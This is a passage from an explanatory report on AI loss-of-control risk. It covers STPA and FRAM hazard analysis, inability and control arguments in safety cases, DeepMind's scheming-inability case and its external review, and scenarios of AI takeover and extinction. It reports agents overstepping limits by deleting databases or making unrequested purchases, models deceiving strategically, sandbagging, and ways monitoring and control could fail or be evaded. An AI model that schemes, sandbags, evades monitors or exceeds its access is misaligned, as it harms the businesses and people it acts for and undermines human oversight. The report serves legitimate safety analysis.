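The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has a more basic objection to adding up barriers. She argues that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety, and that a chain of events does not adequately describe an accident in a complex system. Analysts who look for a chain tend to find a technical fault or a careless operator and miss the wider causes. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies her work to AI.

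*A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* classifies the Swiss cheese model as one of these chain models. That seems slightly unfair to Reason, because his model includes decisions by senior managers among its latent conditions. But the objection clearly applies to the multiplication, which counts only failures.

Suppose the shop tells its agent to delete order records once the warehouse marks them "complete", which happens when the sofa leaves the building. A member of staff correctly confirms each deletion as routine, and the backup keeps deleted records for 30 days. But customers have 60 days to return a sofa. On day 45 a customer asks for a refund, and the shop has no record of the sale. Every barrier worked, so the multiplication would have predicted no losses.

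Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which can be a person, program or organisation, has to keep the system out of dangerous states. It needs the power to act, information about what is happening, and an accurate picture of how the system works. Accidents often happen when that picture is wrong, as it was for FirstEnergy's operators before the 2003 blackout.

In her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the states that could lead to them. The analyst then diagrams who controls what, asks how each control action could cause trouble (for example, by being absent, mistimed or stopped too soon), and works out how each of those problems might arise. For the shop, one dangerous state would be "an order record is missing while the customer can still return the goods". The analyst can easily see the solution from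 that description, without estimating any probabilities.

Several groups have applied STPA to the loss of human control over AI. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) used it on a published sketch of how a developer might argue that its AI is under control, and found causes of harm that a less structured analysis might miss. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, by Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), provides prompts to help safety staff look for such causes. They stress that an AI could operate exactly as its developers trained it and still contribute to a loss. Their framework covers a simple control system and doesn't yet fully deal with several agents working together.

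In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used STPA to study an imaginary AI company that uses an agent to write its own software. They based the company on public documents from real developers and found ways that a shutdown order could come too late, for example because the warning was stuck in a queue or the company took too long to decide. They note that Anthropic and OpenAI both describe monitoring that reviews an agent's work after the session ends. By then, the company may already have accepted the code.

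They also used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which examines how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause an accident. The analysis suggested that safeguards could weaken together over several months. A company in a hurry grants more exceptions to its permission rules and drops alerts that have never caught anything, while its reviewers have more and more code to check. Each decision may be reasonable, but they all reduce safety, and they all result from the same time pressure. An assessor wouldn't find this common-cause failure by checking whether two barriers share a login.

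A new model can cause a similar problem immediately if the monitoring is still tuned to the old one. Reviewers may also be less independent than they look, because they read the agent's explanation of its code before or alongside the code. The explanation shapes what they expect, so even a careful reviewer may check only whether the code matches it.

The documents also named someone with the authority to extend an agent's use, but nobody with the authority to reduce it. Carlucci and colleagues point out that a real company may have someone with that authority without saying so publicly. The furniture shop can avoid the problem by deciding who may switch the agent off on a Sunday and making sure that person knows how.

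This work is more useful for identifying possible problems than for judging how dangerous they are. Carlucci and colleagues had no data from inside a company, so they couldn't confirm that any of these problems occur in practice, and they declined to rank them. They also reject the usual probability calculations for loss of control, because there is no record of catastrophic cases to base the estimates on. The shop can count ordinary deletions, so it has a better basis for estimating how likely those are.

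FRAM also has difficulty with bad aims, because it assumes that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that deliberately adapted to avoid monitoring would violate that assumption. This is less of a problem for STPA, because a dangerous state is dangerous whether the agent reaches it by accident or on purpose. But an analyst still has to think of the state first, so the shop would need to involve someone who knew about the 60-day returns policy.

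## Step six: judging a claim that an agent is too weak to do harm

Listing losses, permissions and barriers is slow, and the furniture shop's owner may hope to skip it. Suppose the company that sells the email agent tells the owner that the agent isn't capable enough to cause serious harm, even if it tried. This is an inability argument. If it is sound, the owner doesn't need to know the agent's aims.

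### How to show that a system can't do something

Developers can make an inability argument as part of a safety case. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. Six British industries already use them. For AI, the paper focuses on catastrophes that cause billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths. A developer might have to show that the probability of such a catastrophe is below, say, 0.1%.

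It is hard to show that a system can't do something, because it may fail a test for reasons other than lack of ability. A toddler who ignores a medicine bottle all afternoon may still be able to open it. A better test is to show the toddler how the cap works, allow some practice, and then see whether the toddler opens the bottle.

The standard inability argument works in much the same way. A red team, whose job is to think like an attacker, lists the ways the system or its users could cause a catastrophe if nobody restricted them. The team then designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a system that fails them couldn't carry out the real strategies either. Developers train the system to do these tasks, for example by showing it how people do them, and then test it. If it still fails, it probably lacks the ability.

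The developer also has to argue that this training brings out whatever ability the system has, and that the system won't acquire the missing ability while it is in use. Finally, the red team has to be nearly as good at finding harmful strategies as the system and its users. Clymer and colleagues think this last point could be hard to justify. Users can connect a model to other software that makes it more capable, and a red team is unlikely to find the best way to do this.

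The earlier notation shows what the argument has to establish. If $H$ is the smallest loss that counts as serious, an agent of skill $k$ is unable to cause serious harm in a single action when

$$L(a) < H \quad \text{for every } a \in R \text{ with } s(a) \le k$$

The claim that an agent is too weak to do harm can be true because $k$ is low or because nothing in $R$ is very harmful. Someone who calls an agent "too weak" is relying on the first reason, but the second may matter more. A weak agent can still do harm if something in $R$ is very harmful, just as a toddler who can't open a pill bottle can still swallow tablets left on the table.

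Clymer and colleagues count a system as unable to cause a catastrophe only if it couldn't do so in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. If the developer's argument relies on monitoring or other barriers, they call it a control argument instead. They expect developers to rely mainly on inability arguments at first and to need other arguments as AI improves.

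### Unable to scheme or unable to do harm

An agent might be harmless because it can't hide a bad aim, or because it couldn't do much damage even with one. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, treat these as two separate arguments. By scheming they mean pursuing misaligned goals covertly and strategically. They divide the probability of an unacceptable outcome from scheming into three factors:

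$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{can scheme}) \times P(\text{will scheme} \mid \text{can scheme}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{will scheme})$$

A scheming inability argument is meant to show that the first factor is small, and a harm inability argument that the third is small even if nobody tries to stop the agent. The paper warns that any actual numbers would very likely be badly calibrated, so the formula is mainly a way to organise the reasoning.

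The first argument can mislead when the agent is weak. If an agent can't scheme at all, the product is zero, even if the agent can delete databases. The formula is correct, but it covers only harm from scheming, and the agent that deleted PocketOS's database doesn't seem to have schemed. Balesni and colleagues say that a comprehensive safety case should also cover less capable models that could do harm without being able to scheme. The shop therefore needs a harm inability argument.

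To make either argument, evaluators usually have to turn the results of many tests into one judgement. Balesni and colleagues describe four steps. The evaluators draw a graph of the abilities that the harm would require and how these depend on each other. They choose tasks that measure each ability, run them, and convert each result into a probability that the model can do the task. Then they combine these into one probability for the dangerous ability as a whole. In practice, evaluators rarely draw the graph or write down the probabilities.

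How the numbers combine depends on the graph. Suppose the only known way for an agent to destroy a company's records has three difficult steps, and tests put its chances at 30%, 20% and 10%. If the steps are independent, the agent succeeds 0.6% of the time. But suppose the agent's own account has permission to delete the records, which nobody included in the graph, and the agent could manage that 95% of the time. The chance that at least one of the two routes works is

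$$1 - (1 - 0.006)(1 - 0.95) \approx 0.95$$

The estimate was wrong by a factor of more than 150, although every test result was correct. A red team that focuses on ingenious strategies could easily make this mistake with a weak agent, because the agent's most dangerous strategy is probably the most ordinary one.

No agreed procedure ensures that the graph is complete. The tasks also have to resemble real work, and the model has to do its best on them. A model that deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging, would look weaker than it is. One precaution is to train the model on half of the tests and measure it on the other half. Sandbagging takes some skill, so it is probably less of a worry with a weak agent, but a route missing from the graph is just as serious as it would be with a strong one.

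Balesni and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which both inability arguments fail. An AI company wants an agent to prepare training data for other models. The agent can do jobs that take an engineer six to eight hours, so it is probably more capable than a weak agent of late 2026. It does well on most tests of whether it can reason about scheming, and people won't always see its reasoning while it works. When the company simulates the job and tells the agent to corrupt the data, the agent succeeds about half the time.

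The company then has to rely on a control argument. Its monitoring software misses 1% of attacks, and human reviewers miss 0.5% of the attacks that the software flags, so about 1.5% go undetected. Half of those fail because the agent makes a mistake, so about 0.75% of attacks succeed. The agent's incompetence only halves the risk, while the monitoring cuts it by a factor of about 67. The figures are invented, but they show how little an agent's lack of skill may contribute to safety when the harmful job is fairly easy.

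### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025 Google DeepMind published one of the clearest real inability arguments, about its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the argument had two main premises. The first was that a misaligned AI would need both top human-level stealth and at least basic situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances) to cause severe harm. The second was that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these. If both premises are true, Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm, whatever its aims.

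DeepMind supported the first premise by comparing AI with employees. Ordinary oversight has kept all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company. To do the same under similar oversight, an AI would therefore need to be as good at avoiding notice as the most skilled people.

Tests of stealth and awareness supported the second premise. The stealth tests check whether the model can achieve a forbidden objective without arousing suspicion. The awareness tests check whether it can work out relevant facts about its own set-up and use them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) reports that a later model passed one of four stealth tests and three of eleven awareness tests.

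Outside testers also found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency to deceive strategically in limited circumstances. Google DeepMind judged that this was "very unlikely" to cause severe harm, because the model wasn't good enough at stealth or awareness. Developers find inability arguments like this attractive because they don't have to prove that the model is honest, which would have been much harder here and apparently untrue.

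The first premise closely resembles the intuition that serious harm requires a lot of skill. The accidents in earlier sections give more reason to doubt the first premise than the second.

### The external review

Developers who write their own safety cases have a stake in the conclusion. Clymer and colleagues suggest that institutions also consider a "risk case" that argues the opposite side, as in a trial. In April 2026 a team led by Stephen Barrett did something similar with DeepMind's argument. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months trying to show that the system was not safe to deploy. DeepMind explained what it meant by its main claim before they began, and later had a chance to comment on a draft.

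The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing the tests and for being unusually explicit about its reasoning. But they couldn't tell exactly what the argument was about, because DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in the paper. Elsewhere it had described severe harm as incidents that "significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers set their own threshold at a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They based this on New York's RAISE Act and a British government scale.

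It was also unclear which system DeepMind's claim covered. It might have been the model alone, or the model with its tools, memory and monitoring. The reviewers' own diagram of an AI system at work inside a company had eleven components, and DeepMind's tests covered only one. The setting was "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The second reading would include far more ways to do harm, because Google runs Search, Android and Chrome. The reviewers also couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used the argument to decide on a release or had meant it only as research.

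Both premises had further problems. The reviewers thought the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on the test tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use. A model may need less awareness than the tests require, because a user can describe its circumstances in the instructions. DeepMind cited "threat modelling and examples" for the first premise, but the reviewers found no formal modelling or worked examples in the paper.

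They also questioned the comparison with employees, because an AI can work faster than people and produce more than they can check, and many copies may make the same mistake. DeepMind had acknowledged several of these difficulties, but thought its conclusion would still hold in the near future. One reviewer made another good point in an early note, that an argument relying so heavily on human oversight looks more like a control argument than an inability argument. The difference matters for the furniture shop, since an agent that is harmless only because someone at Google is watching it may do harm in a shop where nobody is.

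The reviewers say these gaps reflect the state of the whole field. That seems fair, since most of their complaints are about things DeepMind left out, and few developers had published enough to be open to the same complaints.

### Whether past accidents refute the claim

The reviewers cite Knight Capital's trading losses and the CrowdStrike outage as evidence against the premise that severe harm requires great stealth. In each case, a company's ordinary controls let one faulty change through, and nobody had to hide anything. The reviewers think access to a privileged route and the failure of those controls mattered instead.

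Knight Capital is a weaker example than the paper suggests, because its loss was less than half of the paper's own threshold for severe harm. The CrowdStrike outage meets the threshold on its estimated UK cost alone, and that one counterexample is enough to refute the general claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm.

These were accidents, though, and DeepMind's argument is about an AI that means to do harm. In one respect the difference doesn't matter, because CrowdStrike's checking program examined only the file and would have approved an identical one from someone who wanted to crash the computers.

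A company that makes enough changes will eventually make a disastrous one by chance, but an agent that wants to cause a disaster deliberately has to know which change would do it. If one accepted change in 100,000 is disastrous, an agent that can't tell which one is no more dangerous than a careless engineer who makes the same number of changes. To do better than chance at CrowdStrike, an agent would have had to spot a flaw that the company's own tests had missed, and a weak agent probably couldn't.

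The agent could submit bad changes until one got through, but it would need to hide its failures, so stealth matters when harm takes many attempts. It also matters when harm is slow, because a model that distorted a research programme for months would have to avoid notice. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3 Pro applies the premise that harm requires stealth only to three threats, in which a model sabotages code, research or decisions. But a deliberate version of the CrowdStrike update would also count as sabotaging code, and it could have done most of its damage before anyone investigated.

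A weak agent also has to get access to such a route. Very few agents can send an update to millions of computers, and taking that access without permission would probably require skill and stealth. But the agent needs neither if somebody has already given it access or left a powerful token within its reach, as happened at PocketOS.

The accidents therefore refute DeepMind's premise as a general rule, but they don't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could have caused severe harm at Google. To settle that, we would need to know which routes to severe harm the model could reach there and how easy it would be to recognise a disastrous action, and the reviewers couldn't find these details. If a weak agent could do the damage with one obvious action, a test of stealth is mostly irrelevant.

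### How developers argued in 2026

DeepMind has since changed how it uses the argument. In 2025 it treated its tests of stealth and awareness as exploratory, with no explicit rule about what level of risk was acceptable. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) introduced a formal threshold. A model reaches it if DeepMind can't rule out that, without extra safeguards, the model's stealth and awareness would let it significantly undermine human control. DeepMind published the framework on 17 April, ten days before the date on the external review, so it wasn't a reply to the published review.

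Under the framework, a model below all the thresholds counts as an acceptable risk because it shouldn't have the abilities needed to contribute substantially to significant or severe harm. Once a model reaches the stealth and awareness threshold, Google DeepMind will periodically assess the remaining risk, taking into account the model's tendencies and the defences against it. Clymer and colleagues predicted roughly this shift from arguments based on inability to other arguments.

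Recent models have made the awareness half of the argument harder to defend. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a success rate of almost 100% on three awareness tests that no earlier model had solved consistently. The model's results on the other tests were uneven, so DeepMind judged it still below the level that triggers a closer look. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that by August a newer model was even better at awareness and could correctly tell when it was in a test. It was no better at stealth and couldn't get around the test's restrictions, so DeepMind concluded that it had not reached the threshold.

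The argument is still valid if a model lacks only stealth, but it then depends on the stealth tests alone. Suppose the stealth tests and the awareness tests each have a 10% chance of having missed a real ability. If these errors are independent, the chance that both sets of tests are wrong is only 1%. Once a model clearly has the awareness, the chance that the conclusion rests on a mistake rises to 10%. The external reviewers made the related point that either-or arguments often need both halves to give enough confidence. A model that recognises tests could also, in principle, fail them on purpose, though recognising a test is much easier than failing it convincingly.

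DeepMind sometimes relies on tests of a stronger model when it assesses a less capable one. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* refers to the evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro and notes that Flash is less capable. The *Gemini 3.5 Audio Model Card* does the same for a translation model, using the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The stronger model's results are reasonable evidence about the weaker model's skill, but they don't show how much harm the weaker model could do with different tools. For example, a company might let a cheaper model update its customer records without giving the more expensive one access to them.

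The pairs of models in *PropensityBench* suggest that the stronger model's results also don't show how the weaker one will behave. Some developers and researchers now measure a model's harmful tendencies directly. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) measures the model's behaviour to assess the risk of losing control of it, and separately assesses its abilities in areas such as cybersecurity. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* gives Gemini models coding jobs that offer a chance to sabotage the code, sometimes after giving them a hidden goal. These tests address the middle factor in Balesni and colleagues' formula, whether a model will scheme if it can. They can't show that an agent is unable to do harm, but they are useful when its access would let it do harm without skill.

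### Questions to ask about any such claim

The furniture shop's owner can't run a three-month review, but can ask the supplier what exactly it is claiming. The answers might look like this:

| Question | Too vague to check | Specific enough to check |
|---|---|---|
| Which system? | "Our AI assistant" | A named version of the model, with its instructions, memory and connected software, running as one copy |
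| Which tools? | "The usual integrations" | A list of every tool and login, and what each one opens |
| Which setting? | "Retail businesses" | Answering email for a shop with 40,000 customers, where staff check refunds weekly |
| How much harm? | "Nothing serious" | No more than £5,000 from any one incident |
| Valid until when? | "For the foreseeable future" | Three months, or until someone changes the model, tools or duties |

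The question about the size of the harm is easy to overlook because the supplier and the owner may both say "serious" but have very different losses in mind. If the supplier's evidence is that a large AI company found the underlying model unable to cause severe harm, "severe" may mean losses above $1 billion. The owner is worried about losing £50,000, and a model that passes every test in DeepMind's framework could still put the shop out of business.

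The supplier also has to say whether it tested the model alone or the whole agent. Someone who tests only the model may correctly find that it can't obtain an administrator's password, but the shop's agent may already have one in its settings. If the supplier tested the whole agent, the owner should ask whether the test version had the same tools and logins as the shop's. An agent that did no damage when it could only read email may still do damage when it can issue refunds.

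The answer to the last question should be a fairly short period. Google DeepMind's 2025 argument covered Gemini 2.5 Pro's immediate successors for four months. DeepMind also keeps what it calls a safety buffer. If a model is below the alert level, DeepMind assumes that models it develops before the next regular test won't reach the dangerous level. This is sensible if progress is steady, but the reviewers pointed out that developers are working hard to add some of the abilities whose absence the argument relies on. An agent that is aware of its circumstances is more useful, for instance. DeepMind's *Model cards* already list Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon after the August model.

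A claim that an agent is too weak to do harm can also become false without any change to the model. For example, it may no longer be true once the shop gives its agent permission to delete orders.

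## How far the harm could go: outage, mass disaster or extinction

The furniture shop's owner only needs to know whether the shop would survive its agent's worst action. Some writers on AI risk ask the same question about humanity, and a few think that an AI of fairly modest ability could cause human extinction. In the accidents so far, a small action caused a large loss because the hazard was already present in the surroundings. It isn't obvious that a small action could cause a loss a thousand or a million times larger in the same way.

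### Apollo Research's scale

The Apollo Research report with the checklist on access also has a scale for comparing losses. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of an AI. Only 12 were concrete enough to estimate how much harm they would do.

The scale has three levels. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is hard to contain, though people can eventually manage it. Strict loss of control is permanent and affects everyone, as human extinction would. Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded loss of control, and the other four ended in extinction.

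The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is at about $1.4 billion. In 2011 the US government treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation. The same government assessment used $100 million for floods and wildfires, so the line could reasonably be much lower. They put extinction at $550 trillion, and a loss of $D$ dollars gets the score

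$$100 \times \frac{\log_{10} D}{\log_{10}(5.5 \times 10^{14})}$$

Applied to the accidents described earlier, without adjusting for inflation, the formula gives:

| Event | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital's trading loss | $460 million | 59 |
| Line between deviation and bounded loss of control | $1.4 billion | 62 |
| CrowdStrike outage, UK only | At least $2 billion | 63 |
| 2003 blackout, US only | $4 billion to $10 billion | 65 to 68 |
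| Cheapest of the 12 scenarios | $30 billion | 71 |
| Extinction | $550 trillion | 100 |

Each ten-point increase on this scale means a loss about 30 times as large. The loss from extinction is therefore nearly 400,000 times that from the smallest bounded event, if it makes sense to put a number on extinction.

Stix and colleagues use cost to measure both how severe an event is and how hard it is to stop. By this measure, the CrowdStrike outage counts as a bounded loss of control, even though CrowdStrike withdrew the update in 78 minutes and no AI was involved. The scale is therefore better for judging how much damage an event did than whether anyone had lost control.

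### Losses of a few billion dollars

Weak agents can cause deviations. Stix and colleagues cite the database that Replit's agent deleted and a purchase that OpenAI's agent Operator made when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.

A weak agent could cause a loss above $1.4 billion with a single action only in an unusual setting, such as one where it could send an update to many computers at once, as CrowdStrike can.

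Many small losses could also add up to $1.4 billion, if there were 28,000 of them at $50,000 each. A popular model might well be running in more than 28,000 companies, and the NCSC's statement shows that cheap models can already do harm in volume when people direct them. But people could switch the agents off after the first few hundred losses, unless the same fault appeared everywhere at once.

Stix and colleagues are more worried about a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI has enough access, resources and ability to cause at least a bounded loss of control, or could get them by itself, and only a trigger is missing. The trigger might be misalignment or a "pure malfunction", an error with no wrong aim behind it. For example, when people asked some early GPT models about a rare string of letters, the models explained the word "distribute" instead.

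A state of vulnerability is close to a stored hazard, except that its definition includes the AI's ability. It can arise because people give an AI too much access or because a very capable AI gets past its restrictions. With a weak agent, the vulnerability would have to come mostly from people giving it too much access.

Stix and colleagues think that a society in this state will very probably have a disaster eventually, because nobody can guarantee that an AI will never malfunction. They write that "every deployment is a roll of the dice." But a risk that never reaches zero doesn't always add up to a near-certainty. A 1% chance of disaster every year adds up to about 40% over 50 years, while a chance that starts at 1% and halves every year never adds up to more than 2%. The outcome depends on whether safeguards improve faster than access and ability grow, and Stix and colleagues recommend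 layers of safeguards for this reason.

They also say that people should refuse some deployments, such as giving an AI direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits. This rule is especially useful against weak agents, which could hardly get such control unless someone gave it to them.

### Arguments that modest ability could be enough

Horvath's essay *Minimum Viable Exterminator*, written when an early agent program called AutoGPT was attracting attention, makes the most direct argument that extinction doesn't require a superintelligence. Horvath's exterminator must be able to design a method of destroying humanity, carry it out in the real world, and keep extermination as a lasting goal.

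Horvath thinks an AI could be superhuman in one dangerous field without being good at anything else, much as a calculator is better at arithmetic than any person. The AI wouldn't have to understand that it was destroying itself along with everyone else.

Horvath's system needs less ability than a superintelligence has, but far more than a weak agent has. It has to persuade people to help, hide what it is doing and stick to a long plan. A weak agent might make up for some of the missing ability with a powerful specialised tool, which would lower $s(a)$, the skill that an action requires. But the agent would still have to know what to ask for and get everything else done.

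Horvath acknowledges that the argument assumes a very small team of human experts could already do the same thing in theory. Horvath isn't a scientist in the relevant fields and asks readers who are to comment. If this is possible, Horvath argues, nobody has done it because hardly anyone has both the ability and the will.

Horvath also accepts that any one system of this kind would have well below a 1% chance of success, but expects a great many of them. Someone who rolls a billion-sided die a hundred million times has about a 10% chance of getting a particular number. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that each system has at least some chance of success. If one copy of an agent is incapable of the task, the others probably are too, for the same reason.

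The comparison with rolling a die also leaves out that people could take the agents away after a failed attempt. Horvath expects several failed attempts before a successful one and thinks governments might regulate such agents if people discovered the failed ones.

Wood (2023), in *What are the minimum conditions for software global catastrophe?*, avoids the word "AI" because nobody disputes that ordinary software exists and can do harm. Wood gives five conditions:

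1. The software can influence what happens in the real world.
2. It has access, perhaps indirectly, to something physical that can seriously harm people.
3. It behaves in ways that people may not understand or expect.
4. It can anticipate what people will do and take countermeasures.
5. It acts quickly or stealthily enough to do catastrophic damage before anyone switches it off.

The CrowdStrike update arguably met all of these conditions except the fourth. It disrupted hospitals, surprised its makers and did its damage before they withdrew it, but it did not resist removal. The fourth condition may therefore separate a very expensive accident from a global catastrophe, and it is the one a weak agent is least likely to meet.

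A commenter, Nikos Helios, doubted that the fourth condition was essential, because an AI could start fifty harmful plans at once and people might fail to stop one or two. This could work if the plans were quick, but if they took weeks, each clumsy plan would also give people another chance to notice the agent and shut it down, ending all of them.

Kendiukhov's *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* puts more of the blame on people. A government might order an AI company to turn off its safeguards, or a company might skip a safety measure because it adds 2% to costs. Some people might openly help a misaligned AI because they find it exciting or profitable. An AI wouldn't need a brilliant strategy if people kept making basic mistakes. A commenter saw a similar idea in Honnibal's "clownpocalypse" essay, which is about disaster caused by incompetent agents.

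Human incompetence makes an accident worse, as it did at Knight Capital, but it doesn't give an agent abilities it lacks. The AIs that Kendiukhov imagines can do original scientific work, and even they need human helpers. With a weak agent, people would have to provide the dangerous access and most of the expertise, and also fail to react. It would then be more accurate to say that people had caused the disaster with some help from an AI.

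### RAND's study of extinction

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research institute RAND, describes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) a study he led of whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried. His team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They considered nuclear war, disease and climate change.

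They concluded that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors even if it used every warhead in the world. They could not rule out extinction by disease or by extreme changes to the climate, but they judged that every route to extinction would be immensely difficult and that none could happen by accident.

Part of the reason is that extinction is much harder to cause than a disaster that kills nearly everyone. A disaster that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. The survivors would also be scattered and trying to stay safe.

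Vermeer's team found that an AI would need four things to cause extinction. The table compares these with what a weak agent might have.

| What the AI would need | Whether a weak agent might have it |
|---|---|
| An objective of causing extinction | Possibly, since OpenAI's coding error shows that a model can end up with the opposite of the intended aim |
| Control of the key physical systems | Only if people gave it control or left the systems badly protected |
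| The ability to persuade people to help it and hide its actions for long enough | Unlikely, because this takes sustained planning and deception |
| The ability to carry on without people | Very unlikely, because people supply its electricity and repair its computers |

The last requirement is especially hard for a weak agent to meet. Vermeer says that further action would be necessary even after society had begun to collapse, but an agent running in a data centre might lose power long before it had finished.

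The Existential Risk Observatory criticised the study in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, arguing that a superintelligence might find methods that RAND's team never considered. That is a reasonable worry about a superintelligence, but a weak agent is unlikely to come up with a way to destroy humanity that the researchers had not thought of.

Its main objection is that an AI could take control without killing everyone, and then cause extinction later. It cites the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, after which the Netherlands surrendered. By its count, the bombing killed 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the country's population of about nine million.

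This shows that taking over a country may require far less killing than RAND's scenarios do. But the Dutch surrendered to an army that could bomb other cities and then occupy the country. An agent that caused one terrible accident and could not credibly threaten another would not have that power. Taking and keeping control requires planning and the ability to deal with resistance, so the objection matters much more for strong agents than for weak ones.

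Nobody has good data on how far the harm could go. ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *Extinction of the human species*, notes that extinction would require events that have been very improbable in the past or have never happened. The conclusions of RAND and its critics therefore rest on judgement about how hard certain things would be.

### The argument from self-improvement

Another reason to doubt that a weak agent could cause extinction is that an AI able to do so might not stay weak for long. Improving an AI model seems to take less ability than destroying humanity, since many researchers already improve models and nobody has destroyed humanity. An AI capable of causing extinction could therefore presumably have made itself more capable first. On this view, the danger comes from a strong agent, even if it was once weaker.

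The opposite view is that the first AI able to cause a global disaster might be only just able to do it, by analogy with human evolution. Humans may be only just intelligent enough to build a technological civilisation, because the first species able to build one did so before evolution had produced anything more intelligent.

These views differ mainly on how fast AI will improve itself. An AI may pass through the barely dangerous stage in days if improvement is quick, or might remain there for years if improvement is slow and needs a lot of expensive hardware. An agent may also have no access to its own workings, or no interest in changing them.

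Neither view implies that a weak agent could cause extinction. The first AI to cross the threshold might be far less capable than a superintelligence and still be much more capable than an agent that handles two-hour software jobs. The argument from self-improvement also has little bearing on smaller losses, because an agent doesn't need to be able to improve itself to delete a database or disrupt a power grid.

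### A trial with 153 novices

A weak agent would probably have to work through people to do physical harm. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI models helped beginners with difficult laboratory work. Some officials and AI companies worry that such help could make biological weapons easier to produce.

In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on a set of biology tasks. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen group could also use AI models. The models were the best that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered at the time, with their safety filters off.

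Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because handling laboratory equipment is easier to learn by watching than by reading.

The AI did seem to help a little. The researchers tracked 22 intermediate steps, and 21 of them were reached by a larger share of the people who used AI than of those who didn't. On the task where AI appeared to help most, 68.8% succeeded with it and 55.3% without. Hong and colleagues later combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times (a disadvantage) to 2.62 times.

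Only nine people completed the main sequence, so the trial could easily have missed a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. With so few successes, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is stronger evidence that the work is hard for beginners than that AI makes no difference to them.

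For weak agents, the trial's age matters less than usual because the models of mid-2025 were about as capable as some agents that count as weak in late 2026, or slightly more so. The trial therefore gives some reason to think that a weak agent couldn't turn unskilled helpers into competent laboratory workers just by advising them.

The study didn't test an agent acting alone or one working with trained scientists. The participants had four hours of training in using AI and might have done better with more. But they also had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain their own materials, which made the work easier. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. The study also didn't measure harm that an agent can do entirely through software, which requires no manual skill.

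### Whether leverage keeps growing

In the accidents at Knight Capital and CrowdStrike, almost all the effort that mattered came before the loss began. But to cause extinction, an AI would have to keep working after the first disaster, against people trying to survive. The loss would be larger, but causing it would also take more effort and skill. Leverage therefore probably stops growing at some level of harm below extinction, though nobody knows where.

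The chance of success depends heavily on the number of steps in the plan. The agent in the earlier example, which gets each step right 95% of the time, would complete a 200-step plan about once in 28,500 attempts, so if 100,000 copies each tried once, three or four might succeed. It would complete a 500-step plan about once in 137 billion attempts, so 100,000 copies would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of even one success. People who imagine plans of somewhat different lengths can therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether many weak agents are dangerous.

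Real agents can recover from some mistakes, but people would also react to the failures, especially if the agents were trying to kill them.

A large disaster might also end AI progress. A commenter on Kendiukhov's essay imagines AI programs that are good at hacking and running scams but bad at writing secure code. They fill the internet with so much fraud and faulty software that people go back to paper, and factories mostly stop making the chips that AI needs. Weak agents might plausibly contribute to such a terrible loss, but most people would survive it, and the agents would have fewer computers to run on.

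The hardest losses to judge are those between a national emergency and extinction. A weak agent connected to a power grid or a military system could conceivably set off a disaster far larger than the CrowdStrike outage, if the people who built the system had left a way for that to happen. The evidence against extinction does little to rule out such a disaster, because killing a million people would not require the follow-up or the independence from humans that RAND describes.

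The worst harm a weak agent can do may grow over time, as companies give agents more access and as the level of ability that counts as weak rises.

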